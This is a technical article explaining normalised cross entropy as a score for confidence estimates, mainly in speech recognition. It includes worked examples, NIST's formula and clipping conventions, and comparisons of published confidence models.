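# Normalised cross entropy: scoring confidence estimates against average accuracy

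## What is a confidence estimate, and how can a probability be scored?

Normalised cross entropy (NCE) is a score for the probabilities that a prediction system attaches to its own predictions. A speech recogniser, for example, may put out a transcript and, beside each word, a number giving the probability that the word is correct. NCE measures how much better those numbers are than a single constant, the system's average accuracy, repeated for every word. It is 1 minus the ratio of two average losses, one for the system's numbers and one for the constant, so it reports the share of the uncertainty about correctness that the numbers remove. Perfect numbers score 1, the constant scores 0, and numbers that do worse than the constant score below 0. Speech researchers worked the idea out in the 1990s and still use it. The same arithmetic applies to any system whose predictions turn out either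 right or wrong, including language models that answer questions. (Machine learning also has an unrelated training method, noise contrastive estimation, that shares the abbreviation.)

### Predictions, confidences and labels

A prediction is the system's answer, such as a transcribed word, a reply to a question, or a category for a support ticket. A confidence estimate is a number from 0 to 1 that the system gives as the probability that a particular prediction is correct. Someone later compares the prediction with the truth and records a correctness label, which is 1 if the prediction was correct and 0 if not. The label does not depend on the confidence estimate, so a correctly transcribed word has the label 1 whether its confidence was 0.99 or 0.05.

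*A Probabilistic Approach to Confidence Estimation and Evaluation* (Gillick, Ito and Young, 1997) proposed treating confidence as the probability that a recognised word is correct. Confidence estimates can then be checked against data. If a recogniser assigns 0.9 to each of a thousand words and half of them are wrong, 0.9 was a bad estimate.

The confidence need not come from the same calculation as the prediction. A modern speech recogniser builds its transcript out of tokens (words or pieces of words), and at each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The simplest confidence estimate is the probability of the chosen token. But *Leveraging Beam Search Information for Confidence Estimation in E2E ASR* (Jia and Van hamme, 2026) explains that the recogniser searches for the best whole sentence, so it sometimes keeps a token that ranked second at its own step. A second-ranked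 token can't have a probability above one half, even when the rest of the sentence makes it nearly certain. Jia and Van hamme therefore train a small separate network to compute a new confidence from the search's scores and ranks, without changing the transcript.

In speech recognition, labels come from aligning the transcript with a reference transcript. Jia and Van hamme give the label 0 to words that the recogniser substituted or inserted. Words that it missed get no label, because there is no predicted word to have a confidence. Kuhn, Kersken and Zimmermann (2025), in *Evaluating ASR Confidence Scores for Automated Error Detection in User-Assisted Correction Interfaces*, aligned 394,348 word pairs from nine recognisers and had to leave out 7,489 for this reason. Weintraub, Beaufays and colleagues, in *Neural-Network Based Measures of Confidence for Word Recognition*, use a stricter definition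 of a correct word. They also require it to occur at the right time, with more than half of the recognised word overlapping the reference word and more than half of the reference word overlapping the recognised one, so whether a word counts as correct can depend on the definition.

Average accuracy is the fraction of scored predictions that are correct. Gillick and colleagues warn against confusing it with one minus the word error rate, the usual measure of a recogniser's quality. Suppose a recogniser drops one word out of ten and gets the other nine right. Its word error rate is 10%, but its average accuracy is 100%, because every word it output was correct.

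### What people do with the numbers

Confidence estimates can be used to decide which predictions a person should check. In *Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification*, Gupta (2026) studied software that sends IT support tickets to one of eight departments. He assumed that a correct automatic choice costs nothing, asking a person to sort the ticket costs 1, and a wrong choice costs 5. If the probability of a correct choice is p, the automatic route costs 5 × (1 − p) on average, which is below 1 only when p exceeds 0.8. With a conventional text classifier, handing the low-confidence tickets to a person cut the average cost from 0.763 to 0.472 and the share of misrouted tickets from 15.3% to 3.5%. Gupta makes clear that the costs are illustrative, but the same comparison applies with other costs. *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a way to train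 language models so that low confidence can similarly be used to send a question to a human or an expert model.

Some users discard the doubtful items instead. Weintraub and colleagues had in mind recognisers that reject words outside their vocabulary, or that adapt to new speech using only high-confidence words. Confidence can also settle disagreements between systems. Gangbadja, Rouvier and Lefevre (2026), in *Beyond Encoder Fusion*, combined three transcripts of the same recording by a word-by-word vote, weighting each vote by the average confidence of the systems that proposed the word. The word error rate on clean audiobook speech fell from 3.30% for the best single transcript to 3.03%, though some of that gain may come from the voting itself rather than the weights.

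All this depends on good confidence estimates, and the estimates are often poor. Kuhn and colleagues used low confidence to flag probable errors in transcripts. Even with the threshold tuned separately for each transcript, the flags missed about half of the errors, and about half of the flagged words were correct. In a test with 36 people, those who saw flags removed no more errors than they did without them. So anyone who plans to rely on confidence estimates needs a way to grade them.

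### Log loss

Ferrer and Ramos (2024) point out in *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities* that a probability is hard to score because there is no true probability to compare it with. We can check whether a predicted word was right, but not whether 0.9 was the correct probability to give it.

One way to score a probability is log loss, a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the probability the system gave to the actual outcome. For a prediction with confidence c, the loss is −log₂(c) if the prediction was correct and −log₂(1 − c) if it was incorrect. Because the logarithm is to base 2, the loss is measured in bits. A confidence of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.152 bits if the word is correct and 3.32 bits if it is incorrect. Full confidence gives no loss if the word is correct, but an infinite loss if it is incorrect, because the system gave the actual outcome a probability of zero.

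Roulston, in *The Logarithmic Scoring Rule a.k.a. "ignorance"*, traces the rule to the statistician I. J. Good in 1952 and explains what its bits measure. If one person watches the outcomes and reports them to another in code, and both know the forecast, they can use shorter messages for outcomes with high forecast probabilities. The most efficient code uses on average −log₂(p) bits for an outcome with forecast probability p. The log loss is the amount of information the second person still lacks after seeing the forecast.

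In this example, eight of ten predictions are correct. Six of the correct ones have a confidence of 0.9 and two have 0.6. One of the incorrect ones has 0.6 and the other has 0.3.

| Predictions | Confidence | Correctness label | Log loss of each (bits) | Total (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.152 | 0.912 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.737 | 1.474 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 1.322 | 1.322 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.515 | 0.515 |

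The incorrect prediction at 0.6 has a larger loss than the six correct ones at 0.9 combined, even though 0.6 is not a high confidence. The prediction at 0.3 was also incorrect, but its loss is small because its confidence was low.

### Entropy and cross entropy

Before asking what ten particular predictions lost, it helps to know how much loss is unavoidable. Suppose that all anyone knows about a yes-or-no question is that the answer is yes with probability p. Someone who reports p will lose −log₂(p) when the answer is yes and −log₂(1 − p) when it is no. The average of the two, weighted by how often each happens, is the entropy:

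H(p) = −p log₂(p) − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

NIST's *A Tutorial introduction to the ideas behind Normalized cross-entropy*, from the US standards agency that ran evaluations of speech recognisers, explains entropy as uncertainty. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, the maximum for a question with two answers. Whether the sun will rise in the east has an entropy of 0. If a recogniser gets 80% of its words right, the question "is this word correct?" has an entropy of 0.8 × 0.322 + 0.2 × 2.322 = 0.722 bits. At 95% the entropy is 0.286 bits, so a more accurate system leaves less uncertainty even before it supplies any confidence estimates.

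Cross entropy is the mean log loss of the confidence estimates over a test set. The losses in the table add up to 4.22 bits, so the cross entropy of the ten predictions is 0.42 bits. (Authors who use natural logarithms get 0.29 for the same data.)

Gillick and colleagues derive this average differently. They treat the correctness labels as a series of coin flips, each with its own probability of heads, and calculate the probability that the confidences assign to the whole observed series. For the ten predictions, this is 0.9⁶ × 0.6² × 0.4 × 0.7, or about 0.054. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the negative of that sum is again 4.22 bits. The multiplication assumes that the flips are independent, which the three authors concede is somewhat unrealistic. Without that assumption, the cross entropy is still a usable average, but claims about the probability of the series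 or the margin of error on the average become less reliable.

### Why honesty is the best policy under log loss

Log loss is also a proper scoring rule, meaning that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. Many other penalties that are larger for confident mistakes than for hesitant ones lack this property. A rule is strictly proper if every other report has a worse expected score. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, credit the term "proper" to Winkler and Murphy, who wrote about weather forecasts in 1968.

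A short calculation shows that log loss qualifies. Let the true chance that a prediction is correct be 0.8, and let the forecaster report q. The expected loss is

−0.8 log₂(q) − 0.2 log₂(1 − q)

When the true chance is 0.8, a report of 0.7 gives an expected loss of 0.759 bits, 0.8 gives 0.722, 0.9 gives 0.786 and 0.99 gives 1.340. We can confirm that 0.8 is the best report by setting the slope of the expected loss to zero. This requires 0.8/q = 0.2/(1 − q), and the only solution is q = 0.8. The same steps work for any true chance p and lead to q = p. The lowest expected loss, 0.722 bits, is the entropy at 80%. Any expected loss above that, such as the extra 0.064 bits for reporting 0.9, comes from reporting the wrong probability. Statisticians usually call this excess "relative entropy", but the NIST tutorial confusingly calls it "cross-entropy".

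A reasonable-looking score can lack this property. Weintraub and colleagues also proposed a score meant to reflect the quality of both the transcript and the confidences: add the confidence if the word is correct, subtract it if the word is incorrect, and take the average. For a word with a true chance of 0.8 of being correct, a report of c earns 0.8c − 0.2c = 0.6c on average, so the best report is 1. For any word with a chance below one half, the best report is 0. The effect appeared in their own experiment, where the score rose from 0.1532 to 0.4550 when they replaced their network's graded confidences with a hard threshold, which discards information because it can only give 0 or 1.

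### Calibration and discrimination

Confidence estimates can be good or bad in two respects. One is calibration, the agreement between confidence and how often predictions are correct. If a system gives 0.8 to each of fifty predictions and forty of them are correct, it is well calibrated at 0.8. If only twenty-five are correct, it is overconfident. Calibration lets a user apply a rule such as Gupta's break-even point of 0.8 directly. His conventional classifier worked best with a threshold of 0.60, which suggests that its raw confidences were too low and that tickets marked 0.6 were right about four times in five.

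Discrimination is how well confidence separates correct from incorrect predictions, whatever the numerical values. A common way to measure it is to pair every correct prediction with every incorrect one and find the fraction of pairs in which the correct one has the higher confidence, counting a tie as half. The eight correct and two incorrect predictions in the table make sixteen pairs. The correct prediction has the higher confidence in fourteen and ties in two, so the result is 15 out of 16, or 0.94, where 0.5 would mean no discrimination. Dividing all ten confidences by ten would still give 0.94, even though the new values would be far too low as probabilities.

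Gupta found a case in which calibration could be corrected but discrimination did not improve. GPT-4o-mini, a language model, was given a few worked examples in its prompt. It reported a confidence of 1.000 for every ticket and classified 45.9% of them correctly. Gupta then fitted a correction on separate tickets, which changed every confidence from 1.000 to 0.480. This is close to the average accuracy, so calibration is now quite good. Discrimination stayed at 0.5 because giving every ticket the same confidence does not show which ones are more doubtful. More generally, Ferrer and Ramos point out that a system that ignores its input and always reports the base rate is perfectly calibrated but gives its user no information about the case at hand.

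### When is a loss low?

Cross entropy measures both calibration and discrimination, and it comes from a proper scoring rule. However, its value is hard to interpret because part of any loss reflects how uncertain the labels were to begin with, regardless of the quality of the confidence estimates.

The results of Gillick and colleagues illustrate the problem. On recorded telephone conversations, where their recogniser got 66% of its words right, the better of their two confidence models lost about 0.77 bits per word. On newspaper text read aloud, where 88% of words were right, giving every word the average probability of being right lost about 0.54 bits. This constant had the lower raw loss even though it gave no information about which words were wrong. The telephone model did give such information, since a constant would have lost 0.93 bits on the same speech.

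The 0.42 bits from the ten predictions are no easier to interpret. A forecaster who knew only that 80% of the predictions were correct would have reported 0.8 every time and lost 0.722 bits per prediction, so 0.42 is a respectable result. But if a system with 95% of its predictions correct had lost the same 0.42 bits, its confidence estimates would have scored worse than reporting 0.95 every time, which would have lost 0.286 bits per prediction.

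## How is normalised cross entropy calculated?

We calculate the normalised cross entropy of the ten predictions in the example by dividing their mean loss of 0.42 bits by 0.72 bits, the mean loss if every confidence had been 0.8, and subtracting the result from 1.

### The formula, worked on ten predictions

Suppose a test set has N predictions. Let cᵢ stand for the confidence estimate of prediction number i, and yᵢ for its correctness label, 1 or 0. The cross entropy is

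CE = −(1/N) × Σ [yᵢ log₂(cᵢ) + (1 − yᵢ) log₂(1 − cᵢ)]

where Σ means a sum over all N predictions. The label works as a switch that leaves only one of the two terms for each prediction.

The baseline entropy comes from the same formula with the average accuracy, p, in place of every cᵢ. A fraction p of the predictions then loses −log₂(p) each and the rest lose −log₂(1 − p) each, so the mean is the entropy H(p). The score is

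NCE = 1 − CE / H(p)

Some authors write it equivalently as (H(p) − CE) / H(p). *Identifying and Calibrating Overconfidence in Noisy Speech Recognition* (2025) uses this form and describes the score as the information gained from the confidences over an uninformative baseline.

For the ten predictions p is 0.8, so the constant loses 0.322 bits on each correct prediction and 2.322 bits on each incorrect one.

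| Predictions | Confidence | Correctness label | Loss with the confidences (bits) | Loss with 0.8 throughout (bits) | Saved (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.912 | 1.932 | 1.020 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 1 | 1.474 | 0.644 | −0.830 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 1.322 | 2.322 | 1.000 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.515 | 2.322 | 1.807 |
| All 10 | | | 4.222 | 7.219 | 2.997 |

The rows are rounded, so their sums can differ from the totals by one in the last digit. Dividing the totals by ten gives a cross entropy of 0.422 bits and a baseline entropy of 0.722 bits. The score is 1 − 4.222/7.219 = 0.415, so the confidences removed about 41.5% of the uncertainty that remains when only the average accuracy is known.

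The incorrect prediction at 0.6 had the largest loss of any prediction, but its loss was still one bit lower than it would have been at the constant 0.8. The two correct predictions at 0.6 had larger losses than they would have had at 0.8. In total, the loss was 2.81 bits lower than the constant's on the two incorrect predictions, and only 0.19 bits lower on the eight correct ones.

We can also read the total saving as a ratio of probabilities. The confidences give the observed series of labels a probability of 0.054, and the constant gives it 0.8⁸ × 0.2², or 0.0067. The first is about eight times the second, and eight is 2³, so the saving is about 3 bits.

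The base of the logarithm doesn't affect the score, because changing it multiplies both losses by the same number, which cancels when we divide one by the other. With natural logarithms, the two averages are 0.2927 and 0.5004, and the score is still 0.415.

### Why perfect confidences score 1 and the average scores 0

Log loss is never negative, because no probability is above 1. The cross entropy is therefore 0 only if every loss is 0, which requires a confidence of 1 for each correct prediction and 0 for each incorrect one. CE / H(p) is then 0, which gives the maximum score of 1.

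If a system gives every prediction the confidence p, its cross entropy is by definition the baseline entropy, so the ratio is 1 and the score is 0. Any other constant scores below 0, because p has the lowest mean log loss of all constants. The NIST tutorial points out that p can't be known in advance, so even a system that reports its past average accuracy for every word will usually score slightly below 0.

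However, a score of 0 doesn't prove that the confidences were constant. Varied confidences can also score 0 if they raise the cross entropy on some predictions by as much as they lower it on others.

### NIST's version of the formula

The tutorial works with totals instead of averages. M is the number of words in the recogniser's output, m is the number of those words that are correct, and p_c = m/M is the average accuracy. The confidence of a word w is â(w). The total loss of the constant is

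H_max = −m log₂(p_c) − (M − m) log₂(1 − p_c)

and the score is

NCE = [H_max + Σ log₂(â(w)) + Σ log₂(1 − â(w))] / H_max

where the first sum covers the correct words and the second covers the incorrect ones. Both sums are negative or zero, so adding them to H_max subtracts the loss of the confidences. For the ten predictions M is 10, m is 8 and H_max is 7.219. The sums are −2.386 and −1.837, and the score comes out at 0.415 as before. Dividing everything by M turns this version into the first one. The name H_max suggests a ceiling, but bad confidences can lose more than H_max, and the score is then negative.

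The tutorial uses the name "cross-entropy" for relative entropy, the sum Σ rᵢ log₂(rᵢ/sᵢ), where r stands for the true chances of the outcomes and s for the reported ones. It wrongly states that this sum may be negative, when only single terms can be. If the true chances are 0.8 and 0.2 and the report is 0.9 and 0.1, the two terms are −0.136 and 0.200, which add up to 0.064 bits, the penalty we found earlier for such a report. The general proof needs only the fact that ln(x) is never greater than x − 1. With sᵢ/rᵢ in place of x, Σ rᵢ ln(sᵢ/rᵢ) can't exceed Σ (sᵢ − rᵢ), which is 1 − 1 = 0. Reversing the sign gives the relative entropy, which therefore can't be below 0. The mistake doesn't affect NCE scores, because the tutorial's formula for NCE doesn't use this sum.

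### How NIST adopted the score

According to the manual for SCLITE, NIST's program for scoring speech recognisers, NIST asked the participants in its April 1996 evaluation to attach a confidence to every word (NIST, 2004). Each laboratory analysed its own confidences, so there was no common measure. At a review meeting in August 1996, NIST chose a normalised version of what the manual calls "cross entropy or mutual information".

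The next year, NIST's *The 1997 Hub-5NE Evaluation Plan* (1997) required a confidence with each word that a system transcribed from telephone conversations in Arabic, German, Mandarin or Spanish. A system could report the same probability for every word, but NIST expected some applications to benefit from confidences that vary with the speech, and it used the score to measure that benefit. The plan defines a confidence as a probability, but its sample output has numbers such as −12.38 in the confidence column, which suggests that the practice was still new.

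*Improved estimation, evaluation and applications of confidence measures for speech recognition* (Siu, Gish and Richardson, 1997) and *Evaluation of word confidence for speech recognition systems* (Siu and Gish, 1999) developed the information measure further. The present name was in use by May 1998, when *Experiments in confidence scoring using Spanish CallHome data* (Vaver, 1998) used the "normalized cross entropy (NCE) score" to choose between confidence models and between their inputs. By the time of the *Fall 2004 Rich Transcription (RT-04F) Evaluation Plan* (2004), NIST had made the confidences optional but still scored them in the same way. NIST still distributes the toolkit that contains SCLITE, and Jia and Van hamme report the score for their 2026 confidence network.

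### The experiments of 1997

Gillick and colleagues also compared the model with a constant but didn't divide by the baseline. They calculated L, the mean log-likelihood of the correctness labels, which is the cross entropy with its sign reversed. Then they subtracted the L of a constant equal to the long-term average accuracy. They found L unintuitive, so they reported exp(L), the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to what happened. For our ten predictions, exp(L) would be 0.746 for the model and 0.606 for the constant.

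Their confidence model combined five clues about each word:

- its duration
- its score from the language model, which rates how likely a sequence of words is
- how well the sound matched the word, compared with the best match available
- how many alternatives the recogniser was still considering at that point
- the share of the recogniser's 100 best transcripts that had the same word in the same place

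The model multiplied each clue by a weight, added the results and converted the sum into a probability. The researchers chose the weights that gave the highest L on one set of transcribed speech, then tested the model on another. Maximising L also maximises NCE, since the baseline entropy of a given set of labels is fixed. Jia and Van hamme train their network on the same loss.

We can recompute the scores from the paper's geometric means as 1 − ln(model)/ln(constant). Switchboard and CallHome are collections of telephone conversations, and the Wall Street Journal set is newspaper text read aloud.

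| Test set | Words | Average accuracy | Geometric mean, constant | Geometric mean, model | NCE (recomputed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CallHome Spanish | 16,169 | 44.0% | 0.504 | 0.563 | 0.16 |
| CallHome Mandarin | 16,278 | 38.8% | 0.513 | 0.566 | 0.15 |
| Switchboard | 13,161 | 65.7% | 0.526 | 0.587 | 0.17 |
| Wall Street Journal | 6,429 | 87.6% | 0.688 | 0.769 | 0.30 |

These results come from the better of the two versions of the model that they tried. On Switchboard it removed only about a sixth of the uncertainty, but Gillick and colleagues report that the improvement over the constant is far too large to be luck. The improvement is only 0.16 bits per word, which over 13,161 words adds up to roughly 2,000 bits. Even if the words aren't independent and this total overstates the evidence, chance is not a serious explanation. NCE measures how much information the confidences carry,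 whereas a significance test only shows whether they carry any.

The score also depends on which data it is calculated from. On the words used to fit the model, the recomputed score is 0.21 for Switchboard and 0.33 for the Wall Street Journal, a few hundredths higher than on new speech. For the two CallHome sets, the scores are almost the same.

Weintraub and colleagues did divide by the baseline, which is the loss when every word gets the prior (the overall probability that a word is correct). They subtracted the loss of their confidence estimates from the baseline, then divided the difference by the baseline. They did this for three losses: cross entropy, the mean squared difference between confidence and label, and the classification error, which treats any confidence above 0.5 as a prediction that the word is correct and counts the wrong predictions. Their estimates came from a neural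 network with 13 clues as its input. They trained it on about 20,500 words of Switchboard and tested it on about 2,400 more, of which 51.1% were correct. The paper gives the raw losses, and the last column below is recomputed from them.

| Loss on the test words | Prior only | Neural network | Share removed (recomputed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross entropy (natural logarithms) | 0.6929 | 0.5516 | 0.204 |
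| Mean squared error | 0.2499 | 0.1852 | 0.259 |
| Classification error | 48.89% | 27.70% | 0.433 |

So the same confidences removed 20%, 26% or 43% of the baseline loss, depending on the loss function. The highest figure, 43%, reflects only how often the confidences were on the right side of 0.5. A claim that confidence estimates "improve on the baseline by 43%" therefore means little unless the reader knows which loss function was used.

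The 0.204 is also higher than the 0.17 that Gillick and colleagues got on Switchboard, but the neural network wasn't necessarily better, because the two groups used different recognisers, test words and definitions of a correct word. Both groups found that the most useful clue was whether a word kept turning up in the recogniser's other good transcripts. In Weintraub and colleagues' experiment, this clue and the prior together brought the classification error down to 31.4%, most of the way to the full network's 27.7%.

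### Getting the average accuracy right

Weintraub and colleagues define the prior as one minus the word error rate. Gillick and colleagues warn against confusing this value with the average accuracy, which is always higher if the recogniser misses or adds any words. Using the lower value as the prior makes the constant's loss larger than it should be, so the confidence estimates look better than they are.

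We can use results from a March 2000 evaluation (NIST, 2000) to estimate how much NCE changes when one minus the word error rate replaces average accuracy as the constant. For every 100 words in the reference transcript, the CU-HTK recogniser got 77.1 right, replaced 15.2 with a wrong word, missed 7.7 and added 2.5 that nobody had said. Its output was therefore 77.1 + 15.2 + 2.5 = 94.8 words long, and its average accuracy was 77.1/94.8, or 81.3%. Its word error rate was 25.4%, so one minus the error rate is 74.6%. NIST reported an NCE of 0.271 for the system. With 74.6% as the constant, the same confidences would have scored about 0.29.

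The 77.1% is a share of the words in the reference transcript, including the missed ones. The formula uses a share of the words in the output, so the 77.1% isn't the average accuracy either.

### Aligning the output with the reference

SCLITE labels the words of the output using the alignment with the reference transcript that has the lowest total penalty. The penalty is 0 for a matching word, 3 for a missed or added word, and 4 for a wrong word in place of the right one.

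Sometimes two alignments score equally well but label the words differently. Suppose the speaker said "the cat" and the recogniser wrote "the the cat", with a confidence of 0.9 for the first "the" and 0.3 for the second. One "the" is correct and the other is an addition, but the text alone doesn't show which is which. Their combined loss is 0.67 bits if the first one counts as correct and 5.06 bits if the second one does. SCLITE has an option to also match words by their start and end times, which would usually settle this.

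The reference transcript also has to allow for speech that can be correctly transcribed in more than one way. SCLITE can accept both "what are" and "what're", and a transcriber can mark a mumbled word as optional, so that a recogniser gets credit for including it but no penalty for omitting it. These choices change the labels and therefore the score, even though the confidences stay the same.

NCE also depends on the unit being scored. For Mandarin, NIST scored characters instead of words in 1997, and if a system gave only one confidence per word, each character in the word received that confidence. Jia and Van hamme calculate NCE separately for tokens and words. On the same audiobook speech, their main recogniser had an error rate of 5.6% for tokens and 4.6% for words, so the two scores have different baselines.

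### Confidences of exactly 0 or 1

A single incorrect word with a confidence of 1, or a correct one with a confidence of 0, has an infinite loss and would make the score of the whole test set minus infinity. According to the NIST tutorial, SCLITE avoids this by replacing 0 with 0.0000001 and 1 with 0.9999999. An incorrect word with a confidence of 1 then has a loss of −log₂(0.0000001), which is 23.25 bits. A correct word with a confidence of 1 has almost no loss, so perfect confidences still score 1 to six decimal places.

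The March 2000 results provide a check on this rule. AT&T's recogniser gave every word a confidence of 1, and 77.9% of its words were correct. The penalty was 23.25 bits for each of the other 22.1%, or an average of 5.13 bits across all words, compared with a baseline entropy of 0.76 bits. The score should be about −5.74, and NIST's table lists −5.741.

This score depends on the replacement value as well as on AT&T's confidences. If NIST had chosen 0.999 instead of 0.9999999, an incorrect word would have lost about 10 bits and the score would have been about −1.9. So anyone who publishes an NCE for a system that sometimes reports 0 or 1 should also give the replacement values.

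The tutorial recommends that systems with very good confidences use the whole range from 0.000000001 to 0.999999999. As the tutorial describes it, SCLITE replaces only values of exactly 0 or 1, so an incorrect word with a confidence of 0.999999999 would lose 29.9 bits, more than the 23.25 bits it would lose with a confidence of 1.

### When there is no score

The score is undefined if the predictions in the test set are all correct or all wrong, because p is then 1 or 0, the baseline entropy is 0, and the formula divides by zero. The average accuracy already determines every label, so there is no uncertainty for the confidence estimates to remove.

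Small samples often have no NCE because they contain no errors. If a recogniser gets 95% of its words right and its errors are independent, it will transcribe about 60% of ten-word sentences without a mistake, and NCE is undefined for those sentences. It is therefore better to calculate one score from all the words in the test set than to average the scores of single sentences.

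## Why does the score go negative, and how far can it fall?

The simplest way to score below zero is to give every prediction the same confidence and choose the wrong number. Let p be the average accuracy and q the constant. The cross entropy is then

CE(q) = −p log₂(q) − (1 − p) log₂(1 − q)

Subtracting the baseline entropy H(p) leaves the relative entropy between the average accuracy and the constant:

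D = p log₂(p/q) + (1 − p) log₂((1 − p)/(1 − q))

So CE(q) = H(p) + D, and the score is

NCE = 1 − (H(p) + D)/H(p) = −D/H(p)

D can't be negative, because ln(x) is never greater than x − 1. The two are equal only when x = 1, so D is zero only when q = p. Every other constant scores below zero, by D divided by the baseline entropy.

With an average accuracy of 80%, the constants score as follows.

| Constant confidence | NCE at 80% accuracy |
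|---|---|
| 0.50 | −0.385 |
| 0.65 | −0.108 |
| 0.75 | −0.014 |
| 0.80 | 0 |
| 0.90 | −0.089 |
| 0.95 | −0.279 |
| 0.99 | −0.857 |

A small error in estimating average accuracy lowers the score very little. A large error lowers it more if the estimate is too high. When the average is 0.80, an estimate of 0.95 lowers the score more than twice as much as an estimate of 0.65, though both are 15 points off.

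Papers describe the zero point slightly differently. *Word-level confidence estimation for RNN transducers* (2021) correctly describes a negative score as worse than giving every word the average correctness. Laptev and Ginsburg (2022), in *Fast Entropy-Based Methods of Word-Level Confidence Estimation*, replace the average correctness with one minus the word error rate. For the CU-HTK recogniser of March 2000, that constant would have been 74.6%, while the average accuracy was 81.3%. Giving every word a confidence of 74.6% would have scored −0.026.

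### One confident error

Varied confidences can also score below zero, and a single confident error can be enough in a small test set. In the ten predictions, the incorrect one at 0.6 lost 1.32 bits and the score was 0.415. If we raise its confidence to 0.95 and keep the other predictions the same, the score drops to almost exactly 0. At 0.99 the loss is 6.64 bits and the score is −0.322. At 0.999 the score is −0.782, and each additional 9 in the confidence lowers it by another 0.46.

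Good predictions can't make up for this. Raising all eight correct predictions to a confidence of 1 would save only 2.39 bits in total, while the single error at 0.999 adds 8.64. (The Brier score is milder, because no error can cost more than 1.)

A single error affects the score less in a larger test set. With a thousand predictions in the same proportions, raising the confidence of one incorrect prediction from 0.6 to 0.999 lowers the score only from 0.415 to 0.403. But if one in every ten predictions is an error of this kind, the score is −0.782 at any test set size.

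### The floor depends on the software

Log loss has no upper limit, so NCE has no lower limit unless the software clips extreme confidences. Suppose clipping limits the loss on any prediction to L bits. The worst possible system gives 0 to every correct prediction and 1 to every incorrect one. It loses L bits each time, so the floor is

1 − L/H(p)

With NIST's replacement values L is 23.25 bits, and at 80% accuracy the floor is 1 − 23.25/0.722, or −31.2.

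General-purpose software gives the score a different floor. Scikit-learn's *sklearn.metrics.log_loss* clips probabilities at the machine epsilon of the number format, which is 2⁻²³ in single precision and 2⁻⁵² in double precision. PyTorch, a machine-learning library, stops the natural logarithm in its cross-entropy loss at −100, equivalent to a loss of 144.3 bits.

| Clipping rule | Largest loss (bits) | Floor at 80% accuracy | Floor at 95% accuracy |
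|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's SCLITE | 23.25 | −31.2 | −80.2 |
| scikit-learn, single precision | 23 | −30.9 | −79.3 |
| scikit-learn, double precision | 52 | −71.0 | −180.6 |
| PyTorch | 144.3 | −198.8 | −502.7 |

SCLITE clips only confidences of exactly 0 or 1, so a system that used NIST's full nine-digit range in the worst possible way could score −40.4 at 80% accuracy.

Overconfidence alone leaves the score far above these floors. AT&T's recogniser gave every word a confidence of 1 and scored −5.741. At 80% accuracy, a confidence of 0 for every prediction would score −24.8 under SCLITE's rule. So a very low score at high accuracy usually means correct predictions received confidences close to zero.

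### Confidences on unfamiliar speech

Jia and Van hamme's experiments produced negative scores of a more ordinary size. They trained their main recogniser on 360 hours of LibriSpeech, a collection of English audiobooks. Its 12 encoder layers process the sound, and its 6 decoder layers produce the tokens. It chooses a transcript by combining the decoder's score (called attention) with a score from labelling the sound frame by frame (called CTC). Its word error rate was 4.6% on other LibriSpeech recordings and 45.8% on US-accented speakers from Common Voice, a collection of volunteers' recordings.

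They compared five sources of word confidence:

- the raw probabilities of the recogniser, averaged over the tokens in the word
- MLPCEM, a network of about 70,000 parameters that uses the recogniser's internal states and its highest token scores
- Xformer, a transformer network of about 83,000 parameters for the same job
- E2EXformer, with about 100,000 parameters, which predicts word confidence directly
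- SR-CEM, their own network, with about 400 parameters for words

SR-CEM uses only five numbers for each word: its score, the worst rank of any of its tokens, the total scores of the words before and after it, and its number of tokens. Jia and Van hamme first trained all four networks on 100 hours of LibriSpeech. In a second experiment they trained them on Common Voice, using 20,000 utterances for SR-CEM. In the table, "ROC" means the area under the ROC curve, the measure of discrimination that compares pairs of correct and incorrect words.

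| Word confidence | NCE, LibriSpeech | NCE, Common Voice | ROC, Common Voice | NCE after training on Common Voice | ROC after training on Common Voice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 0.336 | −0.485 | 0.792 | −0.485 | 0.792 |
| MLPCEM | 0.337 | −0.278 | 0.774 | 0.073 | 0.780 |
| Xformer | 0.314 | −0.225 | 0.783 | 0.062 | 0.776 |
| E2EXformer | 0.325 | −0.327 | 0.772 | 0.302 | 0.862 |
| SR-CEM | 0.356 | −0.198 | 0.778 | 0.412 | 0.891 |

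All five beat the constant by similar margins on LibriSpeech but do worse than it on Common Voice, at least until the networks have trained on speech of that kind. The raw confidences were off by about 24 percentage points on average, yet they ranked a correct word above an incorrect one 79% of the time.

The constant has an advantage here because it is the average accuracy on Common Voice itself. Someone who had only seen LibriSpeech would have guessed a much higher number. Suppose 55% of the words in a new collection are correct and the user carries over a constant of 0.95. That constant scores −1.0, much worse than −0.485. So the raw confidences may well have been better than anything the user could have replaced them with without transcribing some of the new speech.

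Averaging the token confidences probably made the raw word score worse. The raw token confidences scored only −0.029 on Common Voice. Jia and Van hamme explain that the mean is the expected proportion of correct tokens in a word, but a word is correct only if all its tokens are. If a word's two tokens have confidences of 0.9 and 0.3, the mean is 0.6, but the word can't be more likely to be correct than its weaker token.

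Training on Common Voice raised the scores of MLPCEM and Xformer by about 0.3 each. Their ranking of the words hardly changed, so nearly all of the gain came from better numerical values. SR-CEM improved in both its values and its ranking. The paper's text describes the recogniser as unchanged, but a table caption describes it as trained on Common Voice. The text is probably right, since the raw confidences have the same score in both experiments.

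Jia and Van hamme repeated the comparison with other decoding methods, a different type of recogniser (a transducer), and other speech. For the last four rows of the next table, they trained SR-CEM on the same kind of speech as in the test.

| Test | Raw tokens | SR-CEM tokens | Raw words | SR-CEM words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech, main recogniser | 0.301 | 0.383 | 0.336 | 0.356 |
| LibriSpeech, attention only | 0.264 | 0.289 | 0.351 | 0.324 |
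| LibriSpeech, CTC only | 0.329 | 0.380 | 0.326 | 0.431 |
| LibriSpeech, transducer | 0.105 | 0.353 | 0.179 | 0.142 |
| Common Voice | −0.029 | 0.339 | −0.485 | 0.412 |
| Dutch speech | −0.117 | 0.196 | −0.333 | 0.230 |
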